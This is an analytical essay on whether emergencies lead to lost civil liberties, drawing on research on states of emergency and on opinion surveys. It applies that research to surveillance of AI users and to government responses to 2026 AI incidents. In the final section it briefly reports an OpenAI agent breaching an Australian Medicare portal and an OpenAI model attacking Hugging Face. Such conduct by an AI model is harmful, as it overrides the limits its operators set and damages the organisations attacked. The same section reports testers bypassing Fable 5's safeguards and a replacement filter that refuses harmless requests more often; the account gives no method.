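A few famous cases can't show how often a crisis leads to a loss of rights, so economists and political scientists have studied records of hundreds of emergencies around the world. They mostly study states of emergency, in which a government declares that it is using exceptional powers. In *State of Emergency* (2024), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who have done much of this research, report that nine in ten national constitutions contain rules for such declarations. These rules, which they call the "emergency constitution", set out who may declare an emergency, on what grounds, and what the government may then do. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019, and 99 were under one in early May 2020.

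### Emergencies and democratic decline

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If, hypothetically, 4 in 100 democracies eroded in an ordinary year, about 7 in 100 would erode in a year under emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered as many democracies over the same years but put the increase at 59 percent. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend a good deal on how researchers analyze the data.

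The emergency may not cause the erosion. A president who already wants to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency, and a civil war can lead to both an emergency and unfair elections. The first version of Lührmann and Rooney's paper compared an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of an illness and may also make it worse.

*Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) compared each of 170 countries with itself in other years between 1960 and 2019, so lasting differences between countries, such as a long authoritarian tradition, could not distort the result. It also allowed for changes that affected the whole world in a given year. Democracy declined when governments declared emergencies over armed conflict or mass protest, did not change when they declared them over terrorism, and improved when they declared them over natural disasters.

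The improvement was 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale of electoral democracy. That is too large to take at face value, because years with a natural disaster were associated with a rise of only 0.013. Some countries may have begun formally declaring emergencies at about the time they became more democratic, and comparing a country with itself can't rule this out. The decline during armed conflicts is similarly hard to interpret, because a war can damage democracy whether or not the government declares an emergency.

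The most relevant of these results to an attack that uses AI is that emergencies over terrorism had no effect on democracy. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, likewise warns that research does not firmly support the common claim that terrorism leads to democratic decline. But these studies are only indirect evidence about surveillance, because a country can keep its elections free and still read far more of its citizens' messages.

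### Laws and repression after terrorist attacks

*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) examined 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. More terrorist attacks made a state of emergency more likely, and repression usually rose substantially after a government declared one. Governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, supposedly because they expected voters to dislike them. This is a small reason to doubt that the public always welcomes emergency powers.

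Countries already under a state of emergency also suffered more attacks. That might mean emergencies are ineffective at preventing attacks, or that governments declare them when they have good reason to expect another attack. In their book, Bjørnskov and Voigt treat natural disasters as shocks from outside but terrorism as partly a result of what governments do. This makes the effect of an emergency much harder to isolate when it follows terrorism than when it follows a natural disaster.

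*Legislative Response to International Terrorism* (Epifanio 2011) presents a dataset of 30 kinds of counterterrorism rule in 20 Western democracies from 2001 to 2008, including the government's power to intercept, collect and store communications. Neumayer, Thomas Plümper and Epifanio argue that governments adopting stricter laws mainly follow countries that face a similar threat from international terrorism, rather than all copying one another (replication data in Neumayer 2016). If governments behaved the same way after an AI catastrophe, new surveillance laws would spread first among countries that felt equally exposed.

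Epifanio and Plümper also compared members of the European Union with similar Western countries outside it. Before 2008, EU governments had adopted substantially fewer counterterrorism measures, according to a summary on JEPP Online, a European policy journal's website. Epifanio and Plümper suggest that common EU standards may have stopped governments from continually outdoing one another. This gives some support to the idea that a shared framework might moderate the response to a crisis, though countries outside the EU may have had other reasons to adopt more measures, such as a greater fear of attack.

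### How long emergency measures last

Higgs's ratchet implies that governments keep some of the powers they take in a crisis. In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024), Bjørnskov and Voigt measured how quickly countries returned to their earlier protection of civil liberties after 850 emergencies. A fair share recovered very fast, contrary to the ratchet, but some took a long time and may never have recovered in practice. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency.

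Evidence from the pandemic is also mixed. In *Pandemic Backsliding*, Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) tracked violations of democratic standards in 144 countries and found that most occurred early in the pandemic and that their number then fell. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, however, cites a drop in the Economist Intelligence Unit's global democracy score from 5.37 to 5.28 in 2021, the lowest since the index began in 2006.

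Democracy was already declining around the world before 2020, so the pandemic did not necessarily cause a lower democracy score. The assessments reviewed in *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* suggest that the pandemic added nothing to the global decline in 2020 and little in 2021, although it made existing weaknesses worse in some countries.

### Limits written before a crisis

The most important question for the early-oversight argument is whether governments behave more mildly when the law limited them beforehand. To test this, Bjørnskov and Voigt built an index of emergency powers from the text of constitutions. One half measures how easy it is to declare an emergency, based on whether the executive can do so alone, whose approval it needs and how many grounds the constitution accepts. The other half measures the powers the executive gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending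 basic rights, seizing property or censoring the media.

Several of Bjørnskov and Voigt's results suggest that limits on emergency powers help. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2024), they found that governments declared more emergencies where declaring one was easier. In *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (2022), a study of mostly autocratic countries, they found that governments were more likely to increase repression after terrorist attacks if the constitution gave them more discretion in an emergency.

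They found something similar after natural disasters, which governments can't cause in order to gain power. In up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, serious disasters harmed human rights more where it was easier to declare an emergency. More people also died where the constitution offered the executive more powers, even after allowing for how many people the disaster affected. Yet these results were the same whether or not the government declared an emergency. If the extra powers caused the harm, it should have been concentrated in the countries that used them. Permissive rules may partly be a sign of a government that treats people badly anyway.

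This problem affects nearly all the research on emergency constitutions. A constitution rarely changes, so researchers cannot easily compare the same country with and without limits, as Rydén and colleagues did with emergencies. They instead compare different countries and adjust for measurable differences such as income, population and type of government. They cannot fully adjust for political culture, which may produce both a cautious constitution and a cautious government.

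Rooney tried another solution in a dissertation, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, using data on democracies since 1816. Rooney used differences in how detailed constitutions are to estimate the effect of stronger emergency powers on conflict. The results suggest that such powers give leaders a reason to provoke international conflicts. The estimate is sound only if a constitution's level of detail is unrelated to conflict except through emergency powers, which is hard to prove. The study supports the general idea that emergency powers change how leaders behave, but because it concerns war, it provides no evidence about surveillance.

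#### Evidence from the pandemic

COVID-19 reached almost every country within a few months, which made governments easier to compare. For *This time is different?* (2021), Bjørnskov and Voigt tracked 158 countries daily until May 10, 2020. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency if their constitutions gave them more extra powers for doing so. A score 0.1 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of those powers was associated with about 2.3 times the odds of a declaration on a given day. In the same estimates, governments were also more likely to declare an emergency as recorded infections rose, although Bjørnskov and Voigt concluded that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant.

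*Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020) found no link between declaring a state of emergency and national deaths. Governments were more likely to declare one if their neighbors had, or if their political systems fell between democracy and autocracy. Many did so before the disease had spread locally, so the lack of a link may reflect caution as much as a desire for power.

Some governments could also avoid declaring an emergency by ruling through executive decrees. The table gives the share of governments in each group that declared one, from the figures in *This time is different?*

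| Type of government | Emergency offers fewer extra powers | Emergency offers more extra powers |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, weak decree powers | 79% | 79% |
| Democracy, strong decree powers | 41% | 60% |
| Autocracy, weak decree powers | 18% | 57% |
| Autocracy, strong decree powers | 45% | 20% |

Among democracies with weak decree powers, the size of the extra powers made no difference. Democracies with strong decree powers declared fewer emergencies, but their measures were not necessarily milder. India, for example, ordered a strict national lockdown by decree. A limit on emergency powers may achieve little if a leader has another way to impose the same measures.

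The clearest evidence about how governments behave concerns arrests of journalists. In the first months of the pandemic, 16 percent of autocracies whose constitutions offered few emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 52 percent of those whose constitutions offered many. Bjørnskov and Voigt found no clear difference among democracies. Autocrats have often shaped their own constitutions, so a constitution that grants many emergency powers may only show that the ruler was already repressive. This makes it harder in autocracies than in democracies to tell whether the limits themselves prevented arrests.

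The main international treaty on civil and political rights lets a government suspend certain rights in an emergency if it notifies the United Nations and keeps the restrictions temporary, proportionate and free of discrimination. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) covers 139 countries over 69 weeks. Governments that gave notice were less likely to adopt discriminatory policies, even where democracy was at high risk, but they did not always treat the media better. Only a small minority of the governments that declared emergencies gave notice, and those that did may have been more careful from the start.

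#### Evidence that limits do little

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, found that 115 of 853 emergencies (13 percent) were unlawful, meaning that the government declared the emergency improperly, exceeded its powers or let it run past the legal limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and governments broke them more often after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

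The pandemic reversed part of that pattern. In *Covid and the Constitution* (2026), Bjørnskov and Voigt report that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and also more likely in countries with a stronger rule of law or more permissive emergency provisions. The result for permissive provisions still favors strict limits, but the result for the rule of law suggests that a good record in ordinary times does not guarantee lawful conduct in a frightening new crisis.

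*Much Ado about Nothing?* (2025), Bjørnskov and Voigt's study of counterterrorism laws, is the most direct challenge to the hope that a law passed in calm times will moderate the response to a disaster. They found that the attacks themselves drove governments' responses, and that neither the laws nor constitutional limits did. The laws did not seem to drive restrictions on civil liberties either, which is somewhat reassuring about slippery slopes.

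The studies give moderate support to the claim that limits written before a crisis are associated with milder measures during it. Bjørnskov and Voigt wrote most of these studies using the same index and overlapping data, so they provide weaker support than the same number of independent studies would. The support is weakest for democracies, including the United States and the members of the European Union, where the main AI laws apply.

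### Limits on governments and rules for AI companies

Even strong evidence for such limits would not support modest AI oversight, because an emergency constitution restricts what a government may do to the public, while California's SB 53 requires a company to tell the public and the state about its models without changing the government's emergency powers. Someone who opposes every AI law could accept all the research on emergency constitutions and conclude that Congress should narrow the president's emergency powers. None of these studies compares countries that had regulated a technology's developers before a disaster with countries that had not.

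Research on emergency constitutions offers some help in judging particular clauses of an AI law. It supports clauses that restrict officials, such as the FRONTIER Act's time limits on orders to suspend a model, or a ban on using safety reports to identify users. It gives some reason to be cautious about bills that create a new emergency power, because governments use such powers more often when they are easy to invoke. However, Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that countries without an emergency constitution declare more emergencies than countries with one. This fits the idea that an established procedure is better than improvisation, although few countries lack an emergency constitution, and those that do may be unusual in other ways.

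### Surveillance that the studies miss

None of the emergencies in these studies followed an AI disaster, and the studies measure surveillance poorly. Most rely on ratings of elections, media freedom or physical abuses such as torture, which would not change much if an agency began storing everyone's conversations with AI models. Epifanio recorded laws on intercepting communications, but the wording of a law does not show how many people officials watch. In their 2021 study of the pandemic, Bjørnskov and Voigt left out efforts to track and trace individuals, the closest pandemic equivalent of monitoring AI users, because it was too early to judge the consequences.

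The index also leaves out emergency powers in ordinary statutes. Bjørnskov and Voigt excluded them because a legislature can change a statute quickly in a crisis, so a statute does not really bind the government. This is sensible for studying lasting limits, but it omits most of the emergency powers available to an American president.

Secret programs are the most serious gap. For example, a dataset built from the text of American law would have missed the NSA's bulk collection of call records. Such omissions could also bias the comparison between strict and permissive countries, because a government under tight legal limits has more reason to hide what it does. Strict limits may therefore look more effective in the data than they are.

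## Surveys and experiments on trading liberty for safety

After an AI catastrophe, a government could openly monitor AI users only if voters accepted it, and frightened voters might even demand it. Researchers have asked people how much liberty they would give up for safety, both after the terrorist attacks of 2001 and during the COVID-19 pandemic. There are many polls on AI, but nearly all ask about rules for companies.

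### Americans after September 11

Between November 2001 and January 2002, the political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver asked 1,448 Americans to choose between pairs of opposing statements. On the most general pair, 45 percent said that people would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, while 55 percent preferred to preserve freedom even if some risk remained. Yet 84 percent were at least somewhat concerned about another attack, according to Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002).

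Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, found that people who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less. But people who distrusted the government were less willing to trade civil liberties for security, however threatened they felt. African Americans were also much less willing to do so.

The answers depended heavily on the question. *Bridging Partisan Divisions over Antiterrorism Policies* cites a finding that 86 percent of Americans favored more technological surveillance in public places after the attacks. A question about cameras in public places draws attention to safety, while Davis and Silver's general question also mentioned what people would lose. A government seeking support for monitoring AI users would probably ask a question that draws attention to safety.

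In *Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans’ Support for the War on Terror*, Marc Hetherington and Elizabeth Suhay (2011) used two national surveys to study which people change their minds under threat. They compared Americans by authoritarianism, a preference for order and conformity that researchers often measure with questions about raising children, such as whether obedience matters more than self-reliance. They found that the most authoritarian people favored harsh policies whether or not they felt threatened, while less authoritarian people moved toward such policies when they felt threatened.

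This is a problem for the hope that moderates will keep early controls limited. In Volokh's street-camera example, moderates could join opponents of cameras to block a larger system, but after a catastrophe, many of those moderates might support it. However, Stevens and Banducci (2022) argue that the influence of authoritarian and libertarian outlooks depends on the type of threat, so people may not react to an AI disaster as they did to terrorism.

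Americans became more willing to give up liberties after the September 11 attacks, and that willingness faded slowly. Polls in Davis's book on the period, published by the Russell Sage Foundation, show that in 1996, 32 percent of Americans thought it necessary to give up some liberties, and 53 percent thought so after the attacks. The Pew Research Center found that 55 percent held this view in September 2001 and 40 percent held it ten years later.

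### Surveillance polls before and after Snowden

Polls could not measure support for the NSA's surveillance programs until the public learned of them. In January 2006, weeks after the New York Times revealed the agency's warrantless surveillance, an ABC News/Washington Post poll found that 51 percent of Americans considered it acceptable. In June 2013, days after the first stories based on Edward Snowden's documents, Pew and the Washington Post found that 56 percent accepted tracking millions of Americans' telephone records to investigate terrorism.

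Between 2006 and 2013, acceptance fell from 75 to 52 percent among Republicans and rose from 37 to 64 percent among Democrats, though the two questions described different programs. A Republican was president in 2006 and a Democrat in 2013, so many people seem to have been answering based on who would use the power. This fits Davis and Silver's finding about trust.

Approval of the government's collection of telephone and internet data fell from 50 percent in July 2013 to 40 percent in January 2014 as more documents appeared. Pew also asked repeatedly whether people worried more that antiterrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties or not far enough in protecting the country.

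| Date of Pew's poll | Too far | Not far enough |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | 32% | 47% |
| July 2013, after the first disclosures | 47% | 35% |
| September 2014, during the rise of the Islamic State | 35% | 50% |
| December 2015, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino | 28% | 56% |

The disclosures shifted opinion toward civil liberties, but the shift lasted little more than a year. When Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in June 2015, more Americans were again worried about too little protection than about civil liberties. The court ruling and the expiration deadline therefore probably mattered more than public opinion at the time.

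### Fifteen countries during the pandemic

The largest study of this trade-off, *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023), draws on about 550,000 responses collected in 15 countries during the pandemic. One survey ran weekly in 13 countries from March 2020 to January 2021. Another, with a longer questionnaire and an experiment, reached 13,352 people in seven countries in the spring of 2020.

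People rated their agreement with several statements from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted any score above 5 as willingness. One statement was about sacrificing "my own rights and freedoms" in such a crisis for the health and well-being of society. Another was about relaxing privacy protections so that the government could use personal data to make timely decisions.

Early in the pandemic, about 61 percent of Americans were willing to sacrifice their own rights, compared with over 80 percent of people in China and 42 percent in Japan. Within countries, the poorest quarter of people were 14 percentage points less willing than the richest quarter. In the United States, Black respondents were 8 points less willing than white ones. People whose preferred party was in power were 4 points more willing.

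Anxious people might differ from calm people in other ways, so these differences do not show that fear changes minds. Alsan and colleagues therefore used changes in local death rates. When deaths rose in a region, people there became more worried about their own health, the elderly and the hospitals. They estimated how much this added worry changed views, after allowing for lockdowns, earlier deaths and trends that affected every region. A one-standard-deviation rise in worry increased willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by 10.5 percentage points and willingness to relax privacy by 12.9 points.

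The experiment gave half the participants information about how quickly the disease could spread and overwhelm hospitals, with photographs of crowded wards. China was not part of it. The added worry produced by this information had large effects:

- Willingness to sacrifice one's own rights rose by 16 percentage points.
- Support for relaxing democratic rights and procedures rose by about 14 points.
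- Interest in downloading a contact-tracing app rose by 22 points, which suggests that people were prepared to act on their answers.

Participants also said how many of every 100 expected deaths a policy would have to prevent for them to support it. Without the added information, the average was 49 for tracking infected people's phones and 55 for tracking everyone's. The added worry lowered these averages by about 11 and 14. Participants required only slightly more benefit from tracking a whole population than from tracking the sick. Lawyers treat this distinction as very important, but it may matter much less to a frightened public.

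Willingness to sacrifice rights fell by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation between late March and mid-June 2020, as COVID-19 cases and worry declined. But the link between worry and willingness stayed fairly constant for ten months, which suggests that the public would consent to surveillance for about as long as it was afraid. A single AI disaster might frighten people for a few months, while a series of attacks with freely available models could keep them frightened for years. Higgs's ratchet implies that the surveillance could continue even after people stopped consenting to it.

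Information can push opinion the other way. *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, by Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, reports a related experiment with 8,206 people in five Western democracies. Participants who were told how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them for good, though their support for democratic procedures in general did not rise. Civil-liberties groups could therefore have some influence after an AI catastrophe if they described the proposed surveillance concretely.

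### What people want from AI companies

Polls on AI show broad demand for regulation. In October 2026, 66 percent of Americans, including majorities of both parties, wanted more of it and 12 percent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that nearly two-thirds of voters supported government regulation in September. Navigator leans toward the Democrats and Rasmussen toward the Republicans, so a partisan choice of questions is unlikely to explain the agreement.

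Most of this demand is for something between a ban and no rules. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which favors AI safety regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that mandatory safety and security standards won every comparison that included them and that having no regulation always lost. The participants came from online panels that people choose to join, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

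Support for stopping particular kinds of AI is also considerable. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). That question was about control of AI systems, so the result is not evidence of support for government control of people.

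Many Americans who want AI regulated do not trust the people who would regulate it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said neither party could do a good job on AI. When Navigator Research asked people to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts and 33 percent chose a new federal agency. If distrust has the same effect as it did after September 11, it would make Americans less willing to accept monitoring after an AI catastrophe. But trust in the government rose sharply after the September 11 attacks, and it might rise again.

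#### How opinion changed during the incidents of 2026

The share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for Congress and the president rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 21 percent in October 2026, according to Navigator Research. Support for more regulation rose by only six points over the same period. News about AI incidents, an election campaign and worries about jobs could all have contributed. Most people seem to have already supported more regulation and then come to see AI as a much higher priority. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten voters already called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent in May 2026.

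The research firm Engagious tested persuasive messages about AI before and after the full extent of the attack on Hugging Face became known. In the first round, participants supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Warnings from AI executives persuaded liberals, but not conservatives, that those risks were real. The firm rewrote its script for the second round to use the attack, according to its *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). The study cannot isolate the attack's effect because it had no randomly chosen group that heard nothing about the attack.

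#### The November elections

Polls from the November 2026 elections seem to conflict. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that more than half of voters said AI data centers were a major factor in their vote. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes a survey by the Republican firm Cygnal in which AI drove only 1 percent of votes. In October, 3 percent of voters had named data centers as the country's most important issue.

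The difference comes mostly from the questions. A voter who cares most about prices can still call data centers a major factor, and may connect the two. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that voters object to data centers mainly because they might raise electricity prices. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, but much of the opposition concerned power bills and neighborhoods.

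Cygnal also asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election. Their answers included AI companies, data centers, health insurers, and drug companies. Voters who gave these answers want to restrain powerful firms, and they might be just as hostile to a government that reads private conversations.

### Monitoring the people who use AI

A Canadian poll comes closest to asking about surveillance of AI users. In March 2026, a month after the mass shooting whose suspect OpenAI had previously banned, the Angus Reid Institute surveyed 4,005 Canadians. It asked whether the law should require AI companies to tell the authorities when someone uses a chatbot to discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics. Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) gives the results:

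| Should companies have to report users? | All adults | Men aged 18 to 34 | Men aged 55 and over | Women aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, even if the activity is only potentially illegal | 32% | 17% | 43% | 46% |
| Yes, if it is illegal | 45% | 47% | 40% | 41% |
| No | 9% | 14% | 7% | 2% |
| Not sure | 15% | 21% | 10% | 11% |

Some form of this duty, which would amount to monitoring, had the support of 77 percent of Canadians. Eight deaths, far short of an AI catastrophe, were enough to make it a mainstream proposal. Without a matching poll from before the shooting, it is unclear whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

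The 45 percent who chose the narrower duty may not have considered that a company would have to examine many lawful conversations to identify the illegal ones. The question also left out how long companies would keep the records and whether police would need a warrant to see more.

Canadians who support reporting also worry about privacy. *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) found that 79 percent of the 1,454 people surveyed were concerned that chatbots might violate privacy. The Logic (2026) found a similar mix of views among subscribers to a Canadian business publication, who do not represent the public. Of these subscribers, 77 percent supported mandatory reports of suspected imminent violence, but nearly all had reservations about trusting chatbot companies with their privacy.

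American polls have mostly not covered surveillance of AI users. A typical question, from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), is whether companies should have to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between regulations that differed in purpose, who would write them and whether they were national or international. People preferred safety to innovation and public authorities to technology firms, but none of the options involved surveillance of users. Neither critics nor advocates of early oversight can therefore cite such polls as evidence that the public wants AI surveillance.

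### Whether existing rules would calm people

After a disaster, people might be reassured that an agency already understands the technology, or they might conclude that mild rules had failed and demand much stronger ones. No published experiment seems to have told people about an AI disaster, varied whether a safety law was already in force, and then asked whether they would accept monitoring of AI users.

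Some surveys suggest that people who approve of existing rules worry less about AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) estimates that people who think current regulation is too lax have a 59.8 percent chance of being strongly concerned about uncontrollable AI, compared with 28.7 percent for those who find it appropriate. The rules may have reassured the second group, but people who never feared AI would also be more likely to find weak rules appropriate.

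Using a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. So were people who perceived greater risks. A safety agency that earned the public's confidence might therefore make people calmer about AI but also more willing to give the government new powers.

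An experiment on a different subject shows that safeguards can affect judgments about AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked people to imagine that their company's most advanced model had conscious experiences. Support for the project was 54 percent among AI researchers who read nothing about safeguards and 22 percent among those told there were none. The scenario involved no disaster, so the experiment cannot show what happens when safeguards exist and fail.

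### An experiment that would test the reaction

A better test would randomly assign people to read one of four news stories set in the near future:

1. An ordinary story about AI, with no incident.
2. An AI-assisted attack that kills thousands in a country with no AI safety law.
3. The same attack in a country whose safety law did not reveal the danger.
4. The same attack in a country whose safety law did not prevent it, but where incident reports helped officials identify the model and withdraw it within a day.

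Participants would then rate rules for companies separately from surveillance of users. The surveillance questions would cover identity checks for AI accounts, automatic scanning of conversations, and police access without a warrant. For each measure, participants would say whether they would accept it for a month, a year or permanently. Researchers could also ask whether participants would share their own AI conversations with the authorities, because people's stated opinions may not match what they would do.

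The comparison between the second and third stories matters most. If people demand more surveillance after a law has visibly failed, early oversight that fails to prevent a disaster makes a harsh response more likely. The worked example showed that this increase can outweigh the benefit of preventing some disasters. If the third story produces no extra demand and the fourth produces less, the law would be useful after a disaster mainly for the information it gives officials.

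The experiment would have to be large. Suppose about half the people in one group accept scanning, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points at the usual standard of statistical significance. Each group then needs:

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people

Four groups would require about 6,300 people. To learn how quickly the reaction fades, researchers would have to question the same people again months later, and many would drop out. beSpacific's *New Survey Indicates Americans Remain Fearful of Terrorism* reports that Davis and Silver interviewed 679 of their original participants, or 47 percent, again in early 2003. At that rate, the experiment would have to begin with about 13,400 people to end with 6,300.

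Reading a story is much less frightening than living through an attack, so the experiment would probably understate how much surveillance people would accept. Comparing responses to the different stories could still be informative, because in the pandemic study, worry caused by printed information and worry caused by local deaths changed opinions in the same direction and by broadly similar amounts. Researchers could later add a story in which a company's accident causes the same number of deaths, to test whether people demand surveillance mainly when there is an attacker to find.

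## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

Nobody has run such an experiment, but in 2026 governments faced a milder version of it. AI models broke into other organizations' systems, and testers found a way around the safeguards on one of the most powerful models. Because none of this came close to causing mass casualties, a harsh official response would be stronger evidence of how governments would react to a catastrophe than a mild one.

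| Event | Official response by early December | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| February: a mass shooting in Canada by a person OpenAI had banned | A minister summoned OpenAI's executives | Pressure to pass more chats to the police |
| June: testers bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 | US export order against two models | Officials barred foreigners; everyone lost access |
| June: an OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare data portal | Plans for stricter AI rules | None known |
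| July: an OpenAI model attacks Hugging Face | US: undisclosed arrangements with companies, and new bills. EU: requests for information and planned investigations | None known |

### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public, with extra safeguards against using its hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way around those safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that five other companies also found one.

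At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a license. The ban included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

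Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict what American companies send abroad. He used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes this as the first time the government enforced export controls against access to an AI model. Reuters reported that Lutnick said he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

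The president did not declare an emergency or use any of the emergency laws that seem most relevant to an AI disaster. The government used an ordinary trade law to get a product switched off within hours. A government can therefore act against AI faster than a list of its emergency powers would suggest.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lawyers disagreed about whether Lutnick had this power. Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. But when somebody uses Fable 5, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the user only sends a question and receives an answer.

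Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why that exchange is hard to call an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The regulation Lutnick cited also concerns military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, but his order covered every foreign national. He did not explain which military uses he had in mind.

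The department might answer that access can give the technology away through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories of doing this. According to the essay, however, a skilled programmer can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet export rules do not treat showing a foreigner the running version as an export.

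Rozenshtein considers another theory, that answers useful for a cyberattack might themselves be controlled technology. This would justify blocking those answers, but to block all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted, which was in dispute. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, because existing controls had not traditionally covered it.

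Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23 and asked a federal court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the order a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a ruling.

### How the order ended

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether other public models could do the same things, whether he had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade him to lift the order (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Five weeks later, one of them, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require officials to say in every such order what would persuade them to lift it.

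Officials and Anthropic negotiated for about two weeks. On June 26, Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to find and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said the two sides had been working to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which is a much broader aim than fixing a flaw.

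Anthropic says it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. It also says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic is a party to the dispute, and the administration described the flaw as far more serious. If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a model from hundreds of millions of people over an ability that was already widely available.

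Officials had plenty of information before they acted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organizations for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before the launch. Officials would have learned less from a disclosure law. Their response was still about as broad as it could have been, which is evidence against the hope that well-informed officials will act narrowly.

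Government testers helped afterwards by checking both the old and the new safeguards. Expertise may therefore do more to shorten a harsh response than to prevent one. It also matters who uses the expertise. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

### Pressure to check nationality

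Licensing does not normally involve surveillance, but Lutnick's order allowed Americans to use the models and barred foreigners, so a company could obey it only by finding out who its users were or by shutting everyone out.

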